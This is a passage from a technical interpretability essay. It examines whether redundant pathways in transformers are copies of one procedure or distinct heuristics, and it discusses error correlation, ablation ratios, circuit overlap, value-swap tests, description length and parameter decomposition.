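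A transformer has a similar feature. Errors in either of two pathways have no visible effect when the rest of the network strongly supports the right answer, but they become visible when it doesn't clearly favor any answer. Two unrelated heuristics could therefore fail on the same inputs because those are the inputs on which any failure would show.

Comparing wrong answers is more informative than counting them. Eckhardt and Lee count two programs as failing together whether or not their wrong outputs match, but only matching outputs suggest a shared procedure. If two pathways both answer 85 to 36 + 59, they probably both dropped the carry, whereas answers of 85 and 96 suggest different mistakes. The comparison does not help with yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. Even matching answers do not prove a shared procedure, because several of Knight and Leveson's students had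 the same misconception but wrote different programs.

Failures that rarely coincide don't prove that the procedures differ, either. In an experiment Bishop describes, the strongest negative correlations came from faults in similar functions of two programs. One fault could only change the output to a 1 and the other only to a 0, so the two programs were never wrong at the same time.

A researcher could control for difficulty by training many networks on the same task from different random starting weights. The proportion that fail on each input x would estimate θ(x) for networks of that kind. If two pathways in one network failed together much more often than two separate networks do, they would share more than the difficulty of the inputs. This test needs failures that are common enough to count. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler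 and Finelli, 1991) shows that testing cannot confirm independence when failures are extremely rare. Two programs that each fail on one input in a million should fail together on one in a trillion if they fail independently, so observing even one joint failure would take an impractical number of tests.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Training pushes two heuristics to agree only on the kinds of input found in the training data. On other kinds of input, different heuristics should diverge, while copies of a general procedure should still agree.

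Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted every training example. The first accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the second also requires the brackets to nest properly, so that no bracket closes before it opens. Every network was at least 99 per cent accurate on new strings where the rules agree. On 1,000 strings where they disagree, most networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule, while the judgments of a smaller group seemed to depend only on whether the first bracket was an opening one.

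| String | Counting | Nesting | First bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | accept | accept | accept |
| ((( | reject | reject | accept |
| )( | accept | reject | reject |
|)( | accept | reject | accept |

The first two strings are like the training examples, and more strings like them, however long, would never distinguish counting from nesting. The last two are unfamiliar and are enough to identify all three rules, but a researcher has to suspect the rules before choosing such strings.

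The third group matters most here. Its networks can't have used the first-bracket rule on familiar strings, because that rule accepts half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule survives from early training in a leftover circuit, which the network suppresses on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. These networks all had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which fits the suggestion because weight decay tends to remove unused circuits. If they are right, each network contains a good procedure and a crude heuristic, and no test on familiar strings would reveal the heuristic. However, they did not isolate the circuit.

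Li and colleagues also made every attention head spread its attention evenly over the text. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but the change on unfamiliar strings was often large, and some networks followed the nesting rule better than before. The effects on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.24. They suspect that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on others. Such backups would not be full copies, because they would match the original circuits only on some inputs.

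The study compares separate networks, so it shows that rules can agree in training and diverge later, but not that one network contains both. To test two pathways in one network, researchers would have to ablate each in turn and give the other the unfamiliar strings. Even then, divergence would not prove that the pathways were different heuristics, because training fixes the weights of two copies only as closely as the familiar inputs require, and small differences could grow on longer strings or larger numbers. Agreement would not prove that they were copies either. If an early layer that both pathways share encodes an unfamiliar symbol incorrectly, both will fail, as the two Ariane units did, whatever procedures they use.

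Sun ran a related test on phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, using logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, as in "not (not True)", never changes the answer. But the brackets lowered the model's performance by 40 per cent and changed which connections were important. When expressions also contain "and", brackets can change the answer, since "not (False and False)" is true while "not False and False" is false. The important connections again differed between expressions with and without brackets, but accuracy held up. The change in connections was a bad sign in the first case, but a correct procedure might need it in the second, so only the fall in performance suggests that the model lacks a general rule. Sun did not check which expressions were common in the training data, so the test measures consistency across kinds of input rather than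 behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

Prompts can also distinguish two computations that produce identical text. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences. The model eventually got stuck repeating a phrase in 82 per cent of cases. They then gave it each of these phrases twice, without the original opening, and it produced the same repetition as before, as long as it always chose the most likely token.

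Mahaut and Franzon then had the model choose at random among the more likely tokens. When the prompt contained several repetitions of the bare phrase, the model usually kept repeating that phrase. After a natural opening, it also kept repeating, but the repeated phrase changed more often. Two attention heads favoured the repetition in both settings, while others favoured it in only one.

This is evidence of partly different computations behind one output, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. Mahaut and Franzon translated each head's output into token scores and did not ablate any heads. With a natural opening, the two shared heads peaked later, at about the point where the text first contained two repetitions to copy. A single copying procedure that makes more confident predictions when given more examples could explain some of this. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million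 weights, relied on the same two heads in both settings.

### Noise

Random disturbances offer another comparison. Suppose n pathways each estimate the same quantity, their errors have variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

s² (r + (1 − r)/n)

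If the errors are independent, r is zero and ten pathways cut the variance to a tenth. If r is 0.2, ten pathways cut it to 28 per cent, and adding more cannot bring it below 20 per cent. A transformer adds its components' outputs instead of averaging them, but this multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the result still applies.

The interpretation of r depends on where the noise enters. If an experimenter adds separate noise inside each pathway, r will be near zero whether the pathways are copies or heuristics. The output will become steadier as pathways are added, as Doimo and colleagues found with larger selections of neurons, but this improvement is not evidence about whether the pathways use one procedure.

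Noise that enters before the pathways divide, such as a wrong word in the input, is more useful. Exact copies respond identically to the same disturbance, so r is 1 and averaging doesn't help. Different heuristics may depend on different parts of the input, so a wrong word that misleads one may not affect another. A group of heuristics should therefore resist damaged inputs better than the same number of equally accurate copies.

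Error correlations could mislead the experimenter, because different heuristics that read the same words will have highly correlated errors, while copies of one procedure with different settings may not. In the network that adds modulo 13, for example, changing one input by 1 turns the angle at frequency 1 by 28 degrees and the angle at frequency 5 by 138 degrees. The same disturbance therefore produces different errors in two copies of the same procedure.

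The formula also accounts for Eckhardt and Lee's result. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, then s² is 0.09 and r is 0.79 in the example where 10 per cent of inputs are hard. As more separately written programs join the system, the variance of the proportion that fail approaches 0.79 × 0.09, or 0.071, which is the variance of θ. Adding programs averages out their individual errors but not the difference between easy and hard inputs.

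### Removing several parts at once

The last test ablates parts together and compares the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, applied it to Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of which genes were active in about 100 million single cells. The parts were features, which are patterns in the residual stream that a second, simpler network had learned to pick out. Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, ablated every combination in each set, and measured the effect on features in the model's last layer. For a set A, B and C the ratio is

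R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where each d is the change that the ablation causes. The ratio is 1.0 for a single feature by definition, and it averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for sets of three. Of 5,000 affected targets, 94 per cent showed less damage than the sum and only 7 targets showed more. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant, and that each feature carries a redundant copy of much of the same information.

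Three very different arrangements would give ratios of this kind:

| Arrangement | Damage from removing 1, 2 and 3 parts | Ratio for 2 | Ratio for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies that feed a unit which squares its input | 5, 8, 9 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Three heuristics needed on overlapping sets of inputs | 100, 148, 177 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Three steps of one chain | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

In the first row, each copy contributes 1, so the unit's output falls from 9 to 4, then to 1, then to 0 as copies are removed. In the second, 100 inputs need each heuristic, 52 need both heuristics in any given pair, and 33 need all three. The network gets an input wrong if it loses any heuristic that input needs. An input that needs two heuristics counts twice when the damage from separate removals is added up, but it can go wrong only once when both are removed together. We would therefore expect less-than-additive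 damage from both copies and overlapping heuristics.

The third row contains no redundancy. Removing any step stops the chain, so removing a second has no further effect. This is a serious possibility for Geneformer, because each of Kendiukhov's sets took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11, and the earlier features could feed the later ones. One set also combined features for DNA repair with features for cell division, and its ratio of 0.56 was as low as the ratios for sets from a single biological process. If low ratios came from copies of the same information, this set would probably have a higher ratio, though one set is too few to settle the matter.

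If two parts back each other up, the ratio should be above 1, because removing either one does little harm while the other still works. In GPT-2 small's name task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that removing the name movers and their backups together did about 2.2 times the sum of the damage from removing each group separately. The task with the best-documented backups therefore has a ratio above 1, while the ratios that Kendiukhov takes as signs of redundancy are below 1.

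## Tests on internal variables, circuits and weights

Two pathways can give the same wrong answers while working differently, and two copies of the same pathway can respond differently to the same damage. Some researchers therefore compare the pathways' internals, such as their connections, the values they compute or their weights.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues ran the closest existing test of whether circuits with different wiring compute the same thing. In their copying task, a model reads five random words, then a sixth, then ten more, and then the first five again. It should answer with the sixth word. The rule is the same for common and rare words, so the task doesn't require two mechanisms.

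They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the models' training text, and added a control condition that sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They generated three independent sets of prompts for each of these five conditions, then used each set to search for a circuit in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits. The search tests connections one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a prompt that has random words instead of the repeated ones, and deletes the connection if the model's output hardly changes.

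The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap ranged from 0.79 for circuits from the same band in the smallest model to 0.37 for circuits from different bands in the largest. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. This gap was small but too consistent to be chance. Someone who compared only the connections could conclude that the models process rare and common words by different mechanisms.

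The researchers then added the band-specific connections, those that appeared in the circuits of only one condition, to the core of connections that all five conditions share, and measured how much accuracy rose.

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the connections' own condition

A transfer efficiency of 1 means the connections help equally with every kind of word, and a value near 0 means they are specialised. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the connections' own condition and 73.3 points on the others, so the transfer efficiency was 0.97.

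| Pythia model (weights) | Overlap between circuits from different bands | Transfer efficiency | Accuracy of the common core alone, as a share of the full circuit's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.76 | 81% | 71% |
| 160 million | 0.56 | 93% | 67% |
| 410 million | 0.43 | 96% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.47 | 94% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.37 | 97% | 14% |

The common core accounts for less of the accuracy in larger models, as the last column shows, but in every model above 70 million weights, the connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions made up at least 99 per cent of the accuracy it lacked. The decline may therefore not count against a shared mechanism. Larger models seem to have more routes for the same signal, and the search keeps different ones each time. In the largest model, the circuits from three searches on one band shared only about a quarter of their connections,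 yet each worked as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own.

Finally, they used interchange interventions: they ran a model on a prompt from one band, replaced the residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model now gave the other prompt's answer. Every model except the smallest did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. The rate for the smallest model was only 47 per cent, but that model often gets the task wrong without any intervention.

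### Whether the tests could have found a difference

To check that the tests could detect two different rules, Makou and colleagues also trained ten small transformers to use two. A single token at the start of the prompt indicates which rule applies. One rule is to find the earlier occurrence of a word and answer with the word that followed it. The other is to ignore that context and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. Seven of the ten networks learned both rules with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

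Before the circuit search, ablation confirmed that the rules used different parts in six of the seven networks. Switching off the attention heads in the last three layers damaged the copying rule and spared the table, while switching off the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same search and transfer test on these six networks. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected by chance for circuits of those sizes. The transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

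The researchers note that they built this control on purpose, and that it doesn't show the tests would detect rival mechanisms that arose naturally in a pretrained model. The transfer test could also miss an advantage smaller than 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, depending on the model. The circuits consist of connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, and the search keeps or deletes each connection at all text positions at once, so it would miss any specialisation by position or by feature inside a component. The researchers studied one family of models and two tasks. On the second task, which requires the right verb after a singular or plural subject, transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent, though they repeated only some of the tests.

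The interchange result is also weaker than its score suggests. The researchers report the score at the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then the stream already holds the answer in the form the model needs for its output, so two quite different procedures would pass this test if they both ended by writing the answer in the same format.

High transfer does not establish that the steps are the same either. Many of the band-specific connections involve heads that attend to the start-of-text marker or spread their attention thinly over the whole text. Such heads can improve the output for every kind of word without doing any of the copying. The core that all conditions share is better evidence, because it contains between 85 and 100 per cent of the standard copying mechanism. In this mechanism, one head records the word that came before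 each position, and an induction head uses the record to find what came next.

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a search may return different circuits: the search may be unstable, several minimal subgraphs may do the same job, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two explanations but are only consistent with the third. The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring different procedures from different wiring. It does not show that a language model contains two complete copies of anything, because most of the 75 circuits are different selections from the same set of connections.

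### The same heads with different signals

Shared circuitry can also mislead researchers. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the name task instead of one for the whole task.

An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing the residual stream at the current position with the residual stream at earlier ones. To explain why a head attends to a particular position, the researchers' method splits the stream into the contributions of earlier components, ranks these by their effect on the head's attention, and removes them in order until the head no longer attends there. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the head to attend to that position. Repeating this step backwards from the heads that write the answer gives a circuit for one prompt. In GPT-2 small,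 the average circuit had 85 components and 154 connections.

The circuits fell into groups by prompt format. In GPT-2 small, the order of the names mattered most, so "When Anna and Tom went" and "When Tom and Anna went" led to different circuits even when Tom was the giver in both. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, smaller changes of wording mattered more. The same heads often took part in several groups but received different signals in each, which Franco and colleagues interpret as distinct mechanisms for finding the right name. Across four languages, circuits also reused the same components, but often with language-specific signals.

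These findings complicate the idea of one mechanism with many circuits, but they do not refute it. Makou and colleagues note that Franco's group did not test whether the signals from one prompt format would work on another. Different signals might also carry the same variable. One could mark the repeated name by its identity and another by its position, and pathways using these signals would still be copies if described only by "which name occurs twice". The method also judges a signal by its effect on a head's attention rather than on the answer, although the researchers found that removing signals often harmed performance on the name task.

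Even if the mechanisms are distinct, as premise 2 requires, a single rule might still decide which of them acts on a new prompt.

### Subgraphs that add up to the same answer

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits for one task. After finding two subgraphs for the name task that share only 96 connections, they repeated the search twenty times with a penalty for reusing connections. The twenty subgraphs used about 930 connections each and were right 99.6 per cent of the time on average. Together they used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in all twenty. These subgraphs are active when the model runs normally, whereas backup heads respond to the loss of other heads.

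In outline, the theorem is that several subgraphs with little overlap will be faithful to the same task, where "faithful" means that accuracy falls by no more than a small tolerance when the subgraph runs alone. The argument depends on three conditions. Near the model's normal operation, the score for an answer must be roughly a sum of separate contributions, one from each connection. The number of possible subsets of connections must be very large. The right answer must also outscore the others by enough that small differences in the total do not matter.

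Suppose six connections add 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 to the right answer's lead. The first two together give a lead of 9, and so do the other four. These two subgraphs share no connections, yet running either one alone would produce the right answer with the same confidence. With more connections, ties or near-ties become unavoidable. GPT-2's graph has about 32,500 connections, and just 30 connections have over a billion subsets. If each of the 30 adds between 0 and 1, every total lies between 0 and 30, so at least two subsets must have totals within 0.00000003 of each other.

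The argument only counts subsets, so it applies whatever the connections compute, whether that is one algorithm spread over many connections, several copies, or unrelated heuristics. The theorem therefore explains why searches return different circuits, but it isn't evidence that those circuits are competing mechanisms. Its assumption about sums also holds only approximately, because a later head's contribution depends on what earlier heads have written, as self-repair shows.

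A subgraph tested in isolation can work very differently from the intact model. Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 shared connections to three that give the right answer 86.7 per cent of the time with everything else set to zero. The three form a chain from the input to the first layer's MLP block, then to head 10.7, then to the output. In the intact model, head 10.7 normally lowers the score of a name that earlier parts of the model already predict.

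The surviving connections do not include the ones that determine where the head attends. A plausible explanation is that the head then spreads its attention over the whole sentence and lowers the score of every word in it. In "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", Tom appears twice and Anna once, so Tom's score would fall further and Anna would score higher. This crude counting rule is very different from the procedure in which name movers find the right name and copy it.

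The intact model does not seem to use these connections as a chain. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent, worse than guessing. If they formed a chain, removing one would break it, and removing a second would make no further difference. The connections must have other roles in the full network, and the rule that three of them follow in isolation is weak evidence of which procedures the model runs.

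The same pattern appears at the level of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. In three small models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the right one in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. Replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did so.

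Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. For 13 of the 15 questions where the model's lead for the right answer was below 4, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs existed for only 4 of the 13 questions where the lead was larger.

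Much of this can be explained by addition, since the effect of a subset was close to a scaled-down sum of the effects of its neurons. If effects add, two separate subsets can both overturn an answer only if the whole group can shift the lead by at least twice its size, which is easier when the lead is small. The number of alternative subsets therefore depends on how close the model already was to a wrong answer, as well as on how many mechanisms it has. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, tested at most 11 questions per model, and did not check the separate subsets by having the models write out answers.

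Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how the transfer test can mislead. Twelve neurons in a small Qwen model seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's lead by 27 per cent and had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions made almost no difference, because the values hardly varied. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed, and they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. The heads that attend to the start of the text in the copying task may transfer between bands for the same reason.

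### Swapping values between pathways

A more direct test would take an intermediate value from one pathway and put it into the other. Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, and has two pathways, A and B, that may each compute x + y on the way:

1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the value that A holds for x + y, which should be 9.
2. Run it on 1, 2, 3 with A switched off, so that the answer depends on B.
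3. Replace B's intermediate value with the one saved from A, and let the rest of the network run.

If B uses the same variable in the same way, the answer will be 9 + 3 = 12. If B computes y + z and then adds x, it will treat the 9 as y + z and answer 9 + 1 = 10. The experimenter should repeat the swap in the other direction. The results should also be compared with swapping in B's own value from the input 4, 5, 6, which shows how well the intervention works within B alone.

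The two pathways may store the variable in different forms, so the experimenter will usually need a map from one form to the other. As with causal abstraction, a very flexible map could do the computing itself. To guard against this, the experimenter can use a linear map, fit it on some inputs and test it on others, and check that such a map fails between pathways known to follow different rules, such as the two in the cue-controlled networks.

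A test that allows only linear maps is too strict in some cases, however. In the network that adds modulo 13, the pathway at frequency 1 represents the answer to 9 + 7, which is 3, as an angle of 83 degrees. In the pathway at frequency 5, 83 degrees represents 11. Translating correctly from the first pathway to the second requires multiplying the angle by 5, which gives 415 degrees, equivalent to 55 degrees. No linear map can do this to an angle stored as a cosine and a sine. The test would therefore classify the two pathways as different even though they run the same procedure with different settings, unless the experimenter had decided beforehand to ignore frequency at the chosen level of description and had allowed this kind of map.

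It is not clear that anyone has run this test on a language model, though two experiments come close. Makou and colleagues moved values between prompts but kept them at the same place in the network. Rushing and Nanda gave backup heads the name movers' usual input and showed that both groups respond to it, but they did not compare the intermediate values the two groups compute.

The name task may also be poorly suited to this test. Both groups of heads depend on the same earlier heads, so a swap made before the two routes divide would pass trivially. After they divide, each route is only about one step long, which leaves almost no intermediate values to swap. Pathways that run separately for several layers would suit the test better. Llama-2 seems to use such pathways when it draws an answer from both the question and its own written reasoning.

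The tester must also decide what the rest of the network does during the swap. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their importance in the name task, using two versions of the same kind of replacement. In one version, the rest of the model ran on a corrupted prompt, and the four backups that behave most like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th. In the other, the rest ran on the normal prompt, and those backups ranked between 15th and 128th because other heads were already doing the job. A swap into a backup could likewise appear to fail only because the main pathway was still supplying the answer, so step 2 switches A off.

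### The cost of describing two pathways

Another test measures how much longer a description of the network becomes when it has to include the second pathway. Zip programs work on a similar principle. If the program detects the repetition, two copies of a novel in one archive take up little more room than one copy, while two different novels take up roughly the sum of their separate sizes.

Write L(A) for the length of the shortest description of pathway A, and L(A, B) for the shortest description of both together. The saving from describing them together is

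L(A) + L(B) − L(A, B)

For exact copies, the saving is nearly the whole of L(B), because the second description is just "the same again, over there". For unrelated rules it is about zero. The network that adds modulo 113 with five frequencies shows what lies between. Suppose the circle procedure takes 1,000 bits to describe. There are 56 different frequencies to choose from, so naming one takes about 5.8 bits, and all five pathways together take about 1,029 bits. Five unrelated rules of the same length would take 5,000. (A full description would also say where in the network each pathway lies and how strongly it contributes.)

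Sun's argument that duplicate mechanisms make a network longer to describe depends on the description language. A duplicate adds as much length as the original if the description lists every weight, but almost none if the description can refer back to an earlier procedure.

No method can find the shortest description of every object, so researchers would have to rely on whatever compression they can achieve. A zip program would save very little by compressing a novel together with its French translation, although the two tell the same story. Two copies inside a network may look just as unrelated, since their neurons can be in a different order and can represent the same variable in different directions. A large saving is therefore good evidence that two pathways are copies, but a small one may only mean that nobody has found how to match one to the other. Different heuristics can also share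 a step, such as recognising a digit, which would produce a moderate saving.

The nearest working method to such a test is parameter decomposition, whose first version, in 2025, set out to minimise the length of the description of a network's mechanisms. It splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each piece of the weights detects one pattern, V, in its input and writes one pattern, U, to its output. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and removing any combination of the pieces that are inactive on an input must not change the network's output. Each piece should also be as simple as possible, and each input should activate as few pieces as possible.

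Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, developed a version that takes less compute. It decomposes only the weights the model needs for a chosen set of inputs and collects the rest in one piece per matrix. In a 12-layer transformer, they found 248 pieces that the model uses to complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" (with "np") and "import pandas as" (with "pd"). Some pieces were specific to one of the two lines, and removing these erased that completion with almost no effect on other text.

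They then exchanged the output patterns of two matching pairs of pieces and rescaled them. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", and its predictions on other text barely changed. This is the closest experiment here to a swap between pathways. The two pathways are not redundant, since each handles its own line, but the result suggests that later parts of the model treat their outputs the same way. Describing them as one lookup with two entries would be shorter than describing two mechanisms.

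But the requirement to activate as few pieces as possible can hide redundancy. If two mechanisms can each produce the right output, the method satisfies its requirements best by keeping one and treating the other as inactive. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on a toy model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP blocks. The model reads a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign, and has to repeat the number. To give it two mechanisms, they dropped each layer's contribution 40 per cent of the time during training but always kept at least one, so each layer had to learn to copy the number on its own.

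To find what the decomposition had missed, they removed each piece from the full model and, separately, from a stripped-down version that contained only the active pieces. Removing a piece that has a hidden substitute should do little harm in the full model and more in the stripped-down one. Many of the toy model's attention pieces showed this pattern, so the decomposition had missed many of their substitutes. A decomposition of the parts of a language model that process CSS, the language for styling web pages, showed preliminary signs of the same problem, but the decomposition for the two Python lines did not.

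The check works only when the substitute makes up for nearly all of the loss. Vigouroux and Sharkey say the question is far from settled and that researchers have not yet addressed the problem for the original method either. Finding a single mechanism for a task through decomposition is therefore poor evidence that the network has only one, and it does not show whether a missing mechanism was a copy or a different rule. The toy model would be a good place to try the swap test because each of its pathways is a single head with little room for a different procedure.

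### Evidence from training

The times at which two pathways form during training may also help to tell copies from distinct rules. Copies are likely to form at about the same time, because the same training examples improve both. Distinct heuristics can form at different times, as each becomes useful. For example, the network trained on addition modulo 113 memorised sums before it learned the circle procedure.

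Timing alone can mislead about whether two pathways use the same algorithm. A copy of a pathway may form later in training than the original if it increases the right answer's lead over other answers. Two different heuristics may form at the same time if the same common examples teach both.

Dependence on data is more informative, but harder to measure. A researcher could retrain the network without one kind of example, such as prompts in which the right name comes first, and see which of the two pathways still form. If both survive or both disappear, they probably learn from the same examples. If only one disappears, they probably learn different things. But leaving out data also changes the earlier layers that both pathways read, and a new random start can change which head takes which role. Separating these effects would take several training runs with and without those examples, which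 is feasible for small transformers but expensive for large ones.

Few studies have followed redundant pathways through training. Makou and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, which tracked how Pythia models performed the name task and a second task, using versions saved across 300 billion tokens of training. The algorithm stayed the same while the components carrying it out fluctuated. This fits the idea that several heads can fill one role, so that a replacement head is a copy of its predecessor at that level of description. But according to Makou and colleagues, the study compared whole heads and did not test whether the changes in components affected function.

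That leaves open whether the main heads and their backups form together. Someone could apply the double ablation from *Conditional Co-Ablation* to each training checkpoint of a Pythia model, recording when each head starts to matter and when its backups start to respond when it is removed. If the backups were useful before the main heads formed, they would be better described as an earlier method that the main heads replaced than as spares.
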